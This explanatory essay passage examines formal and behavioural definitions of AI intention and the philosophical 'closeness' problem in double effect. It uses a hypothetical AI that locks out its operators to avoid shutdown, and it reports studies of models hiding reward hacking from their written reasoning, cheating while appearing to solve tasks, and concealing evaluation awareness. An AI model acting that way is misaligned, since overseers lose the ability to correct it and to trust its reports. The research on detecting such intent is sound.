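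Ward and colleagues found two faults in this addition. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility when the user keeps watching. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches that preference or is addictive. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app still running, and the algorithm earns utility whatever it recommends. Suppose this is the best outcome for the algorithm. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm then intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep, which it cannot cause. It does not intend the user to watch while awake, even though it chose its recommendations for that purpose.

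Ward and colleagues replace the requirement that an outcome be the best possible with a more precise way of holding it fixed. They use the word "setting" for one complete way in which all the chance events could turn out. Their Definition 6 allows a variable to be fixed in some settings and to vary as usual in the others. An agent that follows a policy intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if three conditions hold:

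1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with a set of settings in which to hold it fixed, and the given setting is among those paired with the outcome.
2. If those outcomes are held, in those settings, at the values the agent's policy would give them, some reference policy does at least as well as the agent's policy does without any help.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough.

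The third condition requires the set of settings to be minimal, as the set of outcomes must be. When the user is asleep, fixing the fact that the video is playing changes nothing, so the condition excludes those settings and keeps only those in which the recommendation makes the difference.

Suppose we change the valley case so that there is a one-in-ten chance that the public grid will have enough spare power to finish the computation, and the AI must decide before it knows. Building the generator still yields 9, while doing nothing now yields 1 on average. If we hold the electricity fixed only in the settings without spare power, doing nothing yields 10 in every setting, which passes the test. The AI therefore intentionally causes itself to have electricity when the grid has none to spare. When the grid does have spare power, the AI would have had electricity anyway, so it did not intentionally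 cause this, even though its reason for building the generator was the same.

Ward and colleagues' models contain one decision by one agent, so the shutdown variant represents the operators only by an equation, under which they stop the computation if they have access. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to models with several agents, each with its own utility. In one of its examples, a robot on patrol gets in another robot's way without intending to obstruct it.

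### Causes and paths

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, the outcome would not have happened without the decision, if the right background facts are held constant. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause something that it believes would turn out the same whatever it did.

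The agent's own model matters because agents can be wrong. In an example that both papers take from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not cause it intentionally, because he did not know that hitting the pedestrian would kill his uncle.

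A second theorem is that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to the agent's utility. The decision must be able to affect the outcome for the agent to bring it about, and the outcome must affect utility to be part of the agent's reason for acting. In the pollution variant, no such path runs through the smoke, so the diagram alone shows that the AI does not intend the smoke.

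A path alone does not establish that the agent intends the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove only that, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the agent cause the outcome intentionally. With other equations, the agent may not cause it intentionally.

Judging intent by the diagram alone can cast suspicion on an AI that has been given some concern for the people it might harm, while clearing one that has none. Suppose the company subtracts 2 from the AI's utility for sending smoke over the town. The diagram now has a path from the AI's decision through the smoke to its utility. Building the generator yields 7 instead of 9, and the AI still builds it. If the smoke would occur whatever the AI did, doing nothing would yield −2 and building would still yield 7, so the AI does not intend the smoke.

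*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design of a system, so that an outcome counts as intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This test concerns the developers' reasons rather than the AI's. No one designed the valley AI to lock out its operators; it worked out for itself that a lockout would help.

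### Incentives to control, and the coffee robot

Everitt and colleagues had already found the same condition on paths when they studied instrumental control incentives, which they defined to capture the kind of instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. An agent has such an incentive on a variable if it matters to the agent how its decision affects that variable, apart from the decision's other effects.

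To test whether an agent has an incentive to control a variable, keep the agent's best decision in place but let the variable behave as if the agent had decided differently. If the expected utility changes, the agent has that incentive. In the original pollution variant, suppose the AI builds the generator but has only as much electricity as it would have had by doing nothing. It has lost 1 and finished nothing, so its utility falls from 9 to −1, and it has an incentive to control the electricity. If instead the town's air is as clean as it would have been without the generator, the AI's utility stays at 9, so it has no incentive to control the smoke.

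Ward and colleagues' test for intention does the reverse, changing the decision and holding the variable where the original decision would have put it. The two tests therefore give different results when the AI has to pay a fine for smoke. Its utility would rise from 7 to 9 if it could build the generator and keep the air clean, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the smoke, but it does not intend the smoke. An instrumental control incentive shows that a variable matters to an agent, but not which way the agent wants the variable to go.

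Everitt and colleagues use the idea to redesign systems. An algorithm rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends has an incentive to change its users' opinions if that would make them click more. If it is rewarded instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, changing their opinions no longer affects its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops a more general way to remove such incentives during training.

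Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that must get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. They argue that the robot intends each of these steps because, if a step's outcome were guaranteed, the robot could follow a policy that skipped that step.

This argument depends on the reference policy, which has to carry out the rest of the plan. Guaranteeing the beans doesn't help a robot that then does nothing, because no one will grind them. Alternatively, several steps can pass the test as a set, as with Louis's two victims.

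By either method, a valley AI that must both build a generator and lock out its operators intends the lockout. Suppose carrying out the whole plan reduces the AI's payoff from 10 to 9. When the plan is compared with doing nothing, neither electricity nor a lockout is enough alone, because the operators would stop the computation or the power would run out. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would yield 10, so the AI intends both. When the plan is compared instead with building the generator and leaving the operators' access alone, the lockout counts as intended by itself, because the AI could save the effort of revoking their access if they were going to lose it anyway. Only the comparison with doing nothing satisfies Ashton's requirement of means-end consistency, because the other doesn't count the electricity as intended. The AI needs the electricity but would have it under either option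 in that comparison.

### When a means is also an end

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has a weakness that matters for AI systems that come to value power for its own sake. They illustrate it with an example suggested by Sander Beckers. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying will get her good grades, and the grades will get her a job. She values the grades at 10, the job at 10 and the effort of studying at -1, so studying has a net value of 19. She seems to intend both the grades and the job.

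If we hold the job fixed and the student doesn't study, she has the job but poor grades, an outcome worth 10, which is not enough. If we hold the grades fixed, the job follows from them and not studying is worth 20, so the grades pass on their own. The grades and the job also pass together, but the minimality condition rules out the pair because the job is superfluous. By this definition, the student intends to get good grades but not to get a job.

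Considering supersets gave the right result in Louis's case because neither death caused the other. Here the grades lead to the job, so holding the grades fixed satisfies both of the student's desires. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, and assigning the value of 10 to that instead of to the grades. Holding either the job or the sense of accomplishment fixed is then worth 10, and holding both fixed is worth 20. Neither is superfluous, so she does intend the job.

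Ward and colleagues do not discuss the student, but their Definition 6 can have the same problem. If the model leaves nothing to chance, there is only one setting, so fixing outcomes in selected settings can't help. When a single utility node adds up everything the student cares about, the arithmetic is the same as before, and getting the job does not count as intended. Suppose instead that the model has one utility node for the grades and another for the job. Definition 6 allows utilities to be among the outcomes held fixed, so the utility she gets from her grades can take the place of the sense of accomplishment. Fixing it together with the job yields 20, and fixing either alone is not enough, so she counts as intending to get the job. Her desires and behaviour are identical in the two models, which differ only in whether the modeller recorded her utility as one number or two.

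Suppose the AI in the valley also values having electricity for its own sake, by some amount v. Building the generator is then worth 9 + v. With the finished computation held fixed, doing nothing yields 10, which is at least as good as building only if v is at most 1. If v exceeds 1, the cost of getting electricity, the AI would build the generator even if the computation were sure to finish. With a single utility node, the definition then implies that the AI does not intend to finish its computation.

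This flaw never excludes the electricity from what the AI intends. If the electricity is held fixed, the AI gets everything that follows from it without giving anything up, so the AI intends to get electricity however much it also values electricity for its own sake. The flaw doesn't affect whether an AI's convergent subgoals count as intended.

The problem is more serious for what the AI does with the power. Suppose the computation is a program that will empty the townspeople's bank accounts as soon as it finishes, and the AI values this theft at 10. An AI that wanted electricity only for this purpose would clearly intend the theft. If it also valued electricity for its own sake at 2, the single-node model would imply that it didn't. If the AI had to use its new electricity to jam the town's emergency radio before the computation could finish, the model would also imply that it didn't intend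 the jamming, although the plan depends on it. As an AI came to value power more for its own sake, the model would therefore count fewer of the harms it committed with that power as intended.

Separate utility nodes prevent this. If the jamming and the benefit the AI gets from simply having electricity are both held fixed, doing nothing yields 12, against 11 for the original plan. Holding only one of them fixed is not enough. The AI therefore intends the jamming. It still doesn't intend the smoke, because no path leads from the smoke to anything it values. But using separate nodes requires the modeller to know which things the AI values for themselves and which it wants only as means.

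## Can an AI's intentions be read from what it does and says?

Formal definitions of intention usually start from the agent's utility. The valley AI example specified a payoff for the system's computation and a price for its generator. Someone investigating a real data centre would not have such numbers, only a record of what the system did, any reasoning it wrote down, and the activity inside its neural network.

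### Guaranteeing an outcome

Ward and colleagues offer a second, behavioural definition for observers who don't know what a system values. It compares the system's actions in two situations, whereas Definition 6 compares utilities. The observer watches the system act, then arranges for one of the results to happen whatever the system does, and watches again. If the system acts differently, that result was part of its reason for acting. A result can also meet the definition as part of a larger set, subject to the same minimality condition as before.

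An observer could give the valley's data centre a free supply of electricity, for instance, and see whether the AI still builds its generator.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with Definition 6 under two assumptions. The first is that the system is "robustly optimal", meaning that whatever the observer changes, it switches to a policy that maximises its expected utility in the new situation. The second is that it keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative, so it switches when the two tie. Without the second assumption, an AI given free electricity might still build a generator if the generator cost nothing, because it would do equally well either way. The observer would then wrongly conclude that it had never intended to get electricity.

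Real systems are more likely to violate the assumption of optimality. If an AI fails to notice the free supply, it will keep building, and its electricity will look like a side effect. An AI that reacts erratically to any change will seem to intend things it doesn't.

The behavioural test's one advantage over comparing utilities by hand is that the system supplies its own alternative, so the observer doesn't need to choose a reference action. If the valley AI must both build a generator and lock out its operators, it will skip whichever step is guaranteed and carry out the other, so each counts as intended.

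The test still fails to count the bank theft as intended when the AI also values electricity for its own sake. A modeller can correct this with separate utility nodes, but an observer can't do so without knowing what the AI values.

### The 2024 demonstrations

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Earlier researchers had found that an agent trained this way learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when it was anywhere else. Even with the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running. On the behavioural definition, it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, did change its route, so on the same definition it had intended to get the coin.

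On the original levels, both agents would run to the end and pick up the coin. Neither the reward the developers chose nor the agent's success in earning it was enough to show what the agent was after. Ward and colleagues add that nobody can check every set of outcomes in practice, so strictly the experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, by changing its prompts. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

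In another demonstration, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it had not been trying to get the user to say "apple".

A further version added an instrumental subgoal. In this prompt, the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 was instructed to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and turned to "banana" after the user said "monkey". A planner would do the same, but this is weaker evidence than the other cases. Nobody tested whether GPT-4 would skip the "monkey" step if that word were guaranteed in advance. The prompt also named the step, whereas the worry about convergent subgoals is that an AI will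 find them for itself.

### A translation that gives a doubtful answer

The test is least convincing in a case that Ward and colleagues include as a warning. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English at a user's request, but refused when the same request included the sentence "I already know how to make C-4". Guaranteeing that the user knew how to make C-4 changed GPT-4's behaviour, so the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

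Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations for this. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. It would then resemble Chisholm's driver, who doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle, and it would not have intended to teach anyone about explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along, and the explicit mention of C-4 shifted the balance between its training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. In that case, they think, it may have taught the user intentionally.

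On either reading, the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named the explosive. As a control, a user could tell GPT-4 that the text concerns C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal would not be evidence that it had been trying to teach the user. Tests of power-seeking need the same precaution, because telling an AI that its operators have already lost access to the controls may also suggest to it that someone is testing it.

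More recent work changes a model's beliefs through training instead of adding a sentence to the prompt. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, describes a method from Apollo Research and OpenAI for finding models that have come to care about whatever produces their reward, not about the task. The researchers train copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users or the law, likes. They then test whom the model tries to please and how this changes during reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A model that aims to please its grader should follow the grader's supposed tastes when they conflict with the other authority's. When vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the effect did not replicate.

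### Measuring intention under uncertainty

An agent can aim at something and still pursue it badly. According to *Towards Responsible AI*, the agent's training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a world slightly different from the one it acts in. The thesis therefore measures intention on a scale rather than treating it as a yes-or-no question, using a method that Filip Cano Córdoba and colleagues introduced in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023).

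The method asks how close the agent came to doing everything it could to bring about an outcome:

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Here P is the probability of the outcome under the agent's policy, and P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any comparable policy could have given it. A quotient of 1 means the agent did all it could to bring about the outcome, and 0 means it did all it could to avoid it. The difference between P_max and P_min is called the agent's "agency". When agency is low, the agent could hardly have affected the outcome, so a high quotient is poor evidence of intention.

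The thesis tests this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck had blocked the view and a puddle had made the road slippery. Cano Córdoba required an agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. Above that level, he took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. He calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary. The car's quotient was 0.73 and its agency only 0.18, so he could not draw a conclusion about intention from the collision alone.

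The method then generates similar situations, varying how slippery the road is, how cautious the pedestrian is and whether the truck is there. With 21 situations in all, the average quotient was 0.84 and the agency reached 0.50, enough to conclude that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. That was correct, because Cano Córdoba had programmed it to do so whenever it could. A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless driver, which ignored pedestrians, was still at 0.53 after 100 situations, and the method reached no conclusion about it. The thesis acknowledges that these results illustrate the method more than they validate it, since Cano Córdoba designed all three drivers.

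The reckless driver matters most for double effect because its indifference resembles the valley AI's attitude to the town. In the pollution variant, the AI could have left the air clean by doing nothing, but it makes smoke certain. Its quotient for smoke and its agency are both 1, the strongest possible evidence of intention on this measure, even though the smoke plays no part in its plan.

Considering other situations corrects this. Suppose the wind blows away from the town. An AI that wanted people ill would move the chimney, but the valley AI wouldn't, so the valley AI's quotient is 0. Suppose instead that clean fuel is cheaper. The valley AI would buy it, which gives another 0. The average over the three situations is about 0.33, which is already inconclusive, and more situations like the last two would push it below 0.25. The measure can therefore separate side effects from means, but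 only if the investigator includes situations in which the agent can reach its goal without the harm.

False beliefs are harder to deal with. In one of the thesis's examples, a car misreads speed limits of 30 km/h as 80 and accelerates, so it appears to be speeding on purpose, but only in slow zones. Cano Córdoba defends this result by arguing that, for other people on the road, the fault is equivalent to deliberate speeding. That may be enough to decide whether to take the car off the road, but double effect depends on what the agent was aiming at, and the car was aiming to obey the limit.

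### Does written reasoning reveal an aim?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will escape notice. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, shows the written reasoning of an advanced model that was "reward hacking", or earning its reward by a shortcut its developers did not want, on a task that involved repairing a small code repository.

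An AI's written reasoning looks like an answer to Anscombe's "Why?" If the valley AI wrote that it had to cancel the operators' access so that they couldn't stop the computation, the lockout would belong in its series of reasons, provided the AI acted on the reasons it wrote down. Training can make an AI's written reasons differ from the ones it acts on.

Google found an example by accident when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which concern a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from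 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the reasoning had not become useless. But the fall in mentions did not show that the model had stopped aiming at shortcuts. The model was getting worse, and an investigator who relied on the reasoning alone would have thought it was improving.

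Models can also write false accounts of what they are doing. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models and a common training penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. With the penalty, models learned to cheat on their tasks while writing as though they were solving them.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. It analyses agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. An AI trained in this way might describe a lockout as an unfortunate result of a security update, even though its plan would have failed without the lockout.

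An admission is therefore better evidence than a denial, because training often gives a model an incentive to leave a forbidden aim out of its reasoning but seldom an incentive to invent one. Both kinds of evidence may become scarcer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can improve their control over what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

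### Looking inside the network

If a model can think without writing, investigators need another way to learn what it was thinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the Anthropic team that studies the inside of neural networks now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months, partly because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has found it difficult to explain a network's mechanisms completely, but has made more progress in translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

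*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way of doing this. The researchers train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a snapshot of the network's activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description carried more information. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

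This matters for behavioural tests too. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently because of that suspicion, not because of the outcome the tester has guaranteed.

Evidence about beliefs could also settle some doubtful cases. If investigators had known whether GPT-4 recognised the French text as instructions for C-4, they could have chosen between the two explanations of its refusal. The same kind of evidence would identify the car that misreads speed limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report progress on a related tool that picks out the concepts a model uses midway through its reasoning, including in steps it never writes down.

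Finding the concept of a harm active inside a network is good evidence that the model foresees the harm, but it does not show that the model is aiming at it. Strategic Bomber, Bratman's version of the tactical bomber, thinks about the harm he will cause, though it is not part of his plan. To establish an aim, an investigator would still have to find out whether the harm helps to explain the AI's choice, for instance by changing what the AI expects to happen to the town and seeing whether it still builds the generator.

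### Do language models intend anything?

All of this assumes that words like "intend" apply to language models. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against describing them with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends", which encourage people to think of them as human. Ward and colleagues answer that a definition observers can test avoids the problem. Under their behavioural definition, calling an outcome intended makes a precise claim about how the system would adapt if the outcome were guaranteed. That claim can be true whether or not the system has anything like a human mind.

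The drawback of this answer is that the definition covers a great many things. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the sun has already warmed the room to the set temperature, so by this test it intends to warm the room when it turns the heating on. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may attribute intent to any system that adapts, and consider it more appropriate the better the system fits the model of a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 roughly fitted this model because it adapted to new information in its prompts across a wide range of tasks, but they concede that it is unclear how far language models really work this way.

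An approximate description of an AI's intentions is often enough to predict its behavior. If an AI finds another way to keep its operators out each time they block one, they can expect it to try again and plan for that without deciding whether it has a mind. Double effect requires more than an approximate description, because under the doctrine intention helps determine whether an act is permissible. Nobody thinks, for example, that a thermostat's aims affect whether heating the room is permissible.

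## Can describing an intention narrowly turn a harm into a side effect?

Even if we know exactly why an agent acted, we still have to put its intention into words, and a narrow enough wording can leave the harm out. In the diversion variant of the valley case, the AI takes over the power line that supplies a town. If it intends only "to have the current on this line", the town's loss of that current looks like a side effect. The closeness problem is that almost any harm might escape the doctrine of double effect in this way.

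### The cave and the seeming deaths

Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, a Polish survey of the debate, traces the problem to Foot's paper on abortion. In Foot's example, a man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the explorers trapped behind him say that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thinks that believers in the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to explain why. They could reply that his death is so close to what the explorers aim at that it counts as part of the aim, but they would then need a criterion of closeness.

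Bennett's terror bomber makes a similar excuse. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, explain that she needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so her plan would still work if they came back to life afterwards. She therefore claims that she intends their "seeming deaths" and merely foresees their actual deaths.

This form of the excuse is easy to answer. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, replies that the bomber means to make the civilians seem dead by killing them, since she has no special bombs that would only knock them out. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* makes the same reply: she needs some way to produce a convincing scene, and she chose killing over holograms and mind-altering drugs. A miracle that spared the civilians might suit her just as well, but that shows only that she doesn't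 want them dead as an end in itself.

FitzPatrick recognizes that the bomber has a better defense, which is to say that her means is hitting the civilians hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths are a further effect of the bombs. Her case is then like the explorers' case. They don't kill the man in order to blow him to pieces, so asking how they carry out their plan won't show that killing him is one of the steps.

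An agent can more easily excuse a harm by describing its intention narrowly if it is indifferent to the harm. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a magnate tells someone to sneak into a zoo at night and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The gunman argues that he intended to kill a mammal and didn't care whether it was human. The valley AI could similarly argue that it needed a live power line and didn't care that people in the town were using this one.

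### Accepting the narrow description

Some defenders of the doctrine accept narrow descriptions of intentions. John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, who work in the Catholic natural-law tradition, hold that an agent chooses by adopting a proposal, which consists of an end and the means to it. They count any result outside the proposal as a side effect, even if it is certain. They describe a boy who spends his lunch money on a toy aeroplane. He knows he will be hungry that afternoon, but hunger is not part of his proposal, which is to buy the plane and play with it at the weekend.

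This view departs from tradition on some standard test cases. In a craniotomy, a doctor crushes a fetus's skull to remove it and save the pregnant woman. In a hysterectomy for cancer, a doctor removes the uterus with the fetus inside. Catholic moralists have usually held that only the first doctor intends the fetus's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Boyle for the point that it is hard to see why the death isn't a regretted side effect in both cases. The theologian Jean Porter observes that Grisez sometimes puts untraditional views into traditional language, and she counts the distinction between direct and indirect action among his most significant departures from tradition. Koons and O'Brien find a "striking convergence" between Grisez, who opposed abortion, and Judith Thomson, who defended it. Boyle wrote in 1977 that Thomson had shown that some abortions people call direct killing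 are indirect.

Finnis, Grisez and Boyle don't conclude that such acts are permissible. On their wider theory, people must also be fair to those their choices harm, and causing a death as a side effect can be gravely unjust. The explorers could be acting wrongly without intending to kill anyone.

McMahan tests the view on someone who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would allow that the defender intends to incapacitate the attacker and only foresees killing him. That may be tolerable when the victim is an aggressor, but the terror bomber is a harder case. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle regard terror bombing as intentional killing, but it isn't clear what stops a bomber from adopting the narrower proposal that Bennett describes. If nothing does, the doctrine no longer explains the contrast that made it attractive, and the case for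 condemning her but not the tactical bomber has to rest on a rule about fairness. Applied to the valley, the strict view would mean that the doctrine rules out almost nothing that an AI indifferent to the town might do, and objections would have to rest on fairness alone.

### Harm that makes up the means

FitzPatrick tries to supply the missing criterion. If what an agent intends only causes a foreseen harm, the agent can intend it without intending the harm. But if it *constitutes* the harm, meaning that the harm consists in it, the agent intends both. Turning a runaway trolley onto a side track causes the death of a man further down the line. By contrast, a man's being blown to pieces constitutes his being killed, since it doesn't kill him through some later process. FitzPatrick compares this with archery, where nobody can aim at a spot on the target without aiming at the target.

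By FitzPatrick's criterion, some of the harms in the diversion variant are side effects, but the town's loss of electricity is intended. His closest case is a person who needs a plank that someone else is standing on. He pulls it out and the other person falls. He intends to remove the plank, which causes the injury but doesn't constitute it. The cold houses and the danger to people on medical equipment in the valley are likewise side effects. But the AI takes all the current the line can carry, and its having the whole supply constitutes the town's having none, so the criterion counts that loss as intended.

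Timing causes trouble for this account. FitzPatrick accepts that someone who slashes an attacker to get away needn't intend his death the next day, even if she foresees it, because the cut and the death are separate events. If the explorers had a smaller charge that would push the stuck man out of the cave with injuries certain to kill him overnight, his death would become a side effect by the same reasoning. Yet they would be just as sure that he would die, and they would have used his body in the same way. FitzPatrick says that grey areas between such cases are harmless, as dusk doesn't stop us telling day from night. But the smaller charge falls clearly on one side of the line, and the line seems to be in the wrong place.

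He also holds that a pilot who flattens a whole district to kill one militant intends the residents' deaths, since destroying an area constitutes destroying whatever lives in it. He says the same about destroying a military bunker with innocent people held inside. It seems to follow that a tactical bomber who destroys a munitions factory intends to kill the workers inside but not the families next door, although neither group's death helps him.

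FitzPatrick limits his criterion to natural connections, which excludes connections that other people create. For example, a university may have a rule that a student with an F can't receive financial aid. Getting an F then constitutes losing eligibility, but a teacher who dislikes the rule can give the deserved grade without intending the loss. An AI could exploit this exception. Suppose that, instead of seizing the line, it signs a contract for the valley's entire supply, and the electricity company's rules then require the company to disconnect the town. The houses get just as cold, but the AI can now attribute the connection between its gain and the town's loss to the company.

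Anton Markoc's 2016 thesis raises two objections to FitzPatrick's appeal to constitution. The first is that "constitution" seems to mean only that physical laws produce the harm under normal conditions, which would make it a kind of causation. FitzPatrick can answer this in the clear cases by pointing out that the trolley's turning and the man's death happen at different places and times. The second objection is more damaging. Someone who saves five people may know that five is a prime number without intending to save a prime number of people. Intending one fact therefore doesn't automatically mean intending another, however closely the two are connected, and FitzPatrick needs a further reason to think that it does when the second fact is a harm.

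### Other criteria

A simpler proposal is that agents intend whatever is certain to accompany their means. This would rule out tactical bombing along with terror bombing, and FitzPatrick and Markoc both reject it. Markoc considers a more careful version, on which agents intend a harm if only a very unusual turn of events could separate it from their means. But a trolley is no more likely to spare a man trapped on the side track than a man pushed in front of it, so this version treats both deaths alike. A test of strict logical necessity would count too little as intended. A crushed skull doesn't logically entail death, since a miracle is conceivable, so the death in the craniotomy case wouldn't count as intended.

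Even if the means and the harm are the same act, it doesn't follow that the harm is intended. Many philosophers accept that turning the trolley is killing the man on the side track, under another description. If that were enough to make the killing intended, anyone who turned the trolley would intend to kill him. Markoc imagines a switch that starts a robot, which starts another, and so on through a hundred robots until the last pushes a man off a bridge. Even if pressing the switch is the same act as pushing the man, the two descriptions can play different parts in someone's plan.

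Ralph Wedgwood considers a person who pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body will stop a trolley. In a passage quoted in Black (2019), *Closeness, conscience, and best interests*, Wedgwood grants that the pusher could claim to intend only a collision, because if the man miraculously survived, the pusher's intention wouldn't require killing him. Wedgwood's solution, as Markoc reports it, is to ask how a virtuous person would react to the intended event, knowing how such events usually turn out but not the details of the case. News that a trolley has hit a man is bad news, so the pusher intends something bad. Markoc replies that the reaction depends on the wording. "Someone diverted a trolley" is dull, while "someone diverted a trolley towards a trapped man" is horrifying. The same goes for "an AI connected a power line to a data centre" and "an AI cut off a town". The test is meant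 to stop people from choosing convenient descriptions, but its result depends on which description they choose.

Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, would settle whether a harm is a side effect by our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given thing. On that approach, we need no theory of closeness, because everyone knows that blowing a man to pieces counts as killing him. This works well for familiar acts but helps less with an AI that rearranges a power grid in a way nobody has tried before.

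How people ordinarily judge intention may also depend on the moral judgement it is supposed to inform. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In its example, someone saves a rare wildflower by turning a trolley onto a track where it will kill a workman. If people say that this person intended the death, but that someone who turned the same trolley to save five people did not, they are basing their view of the agent's intention on their moral judgement of the act.

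### Changing the rule instead of the intention

Pruss (2020) compares an intention to an arrow and the forbidden outcome to a target. The criteria above widen the arrow so that it hits more often, whereas Pruss prefers to keep the arrow sharp and enlarge the target. He suggests that a moral prohibition has a part that the agent must intend and a part that the agent need only know. A murderer has to intend something like a killing but needn't intend to kill the victim *as* an innocent person; knowing that the victim is innocent is enough.

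More of the prohibition can then depend on what the agent knows. Pruss tries a version for murder, on which it is wrong to act with the intention of imposing an arrangement on bits of matter if the agent knows that they are parts of an innocent person and that the arrangement rules out life, both normally and in this case. The explorers know that the bits of matter are a man, and they intend the rearrangement, so the prohibition covers them even if they say they don't want him dead. The gunman in the zoo raises no difficulty if he recognised the zookeeper as a human being before he fired.

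A corresponding rule for the valley would forbid an AI to take over a power line that it knows people depend on, even if it wanted only the current. A drawback of Pruss's method is that he offers no general formula and expects each prohibition to need its own division between what the agent intends and what it knows. He has in mind absolute wrongs, such as murder and idolatry, and hopes there are few of them. The harms that an AI might do while gathering resources are far more varied, and most of them are not absolute wrongs. Somebody would have to write separate rules for electricity, water, and things that no one has yet thought of protecting.

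### Where the debate stands

In *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless rejected every recent solution they considered. They argued that a fine enough description can remove the intention to harm from almost any case, including the standard examples of intended harm, and that repeated failures to prevent this suggest the problem can't be solved. They suspected that the solutions fail because they rest on the idea that people must not aim at evil, which Nelkin and Rickless consider flawed in itself. They would drop the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm and ask instead whether an agent intends to involve people in something that it foresees will harm them.

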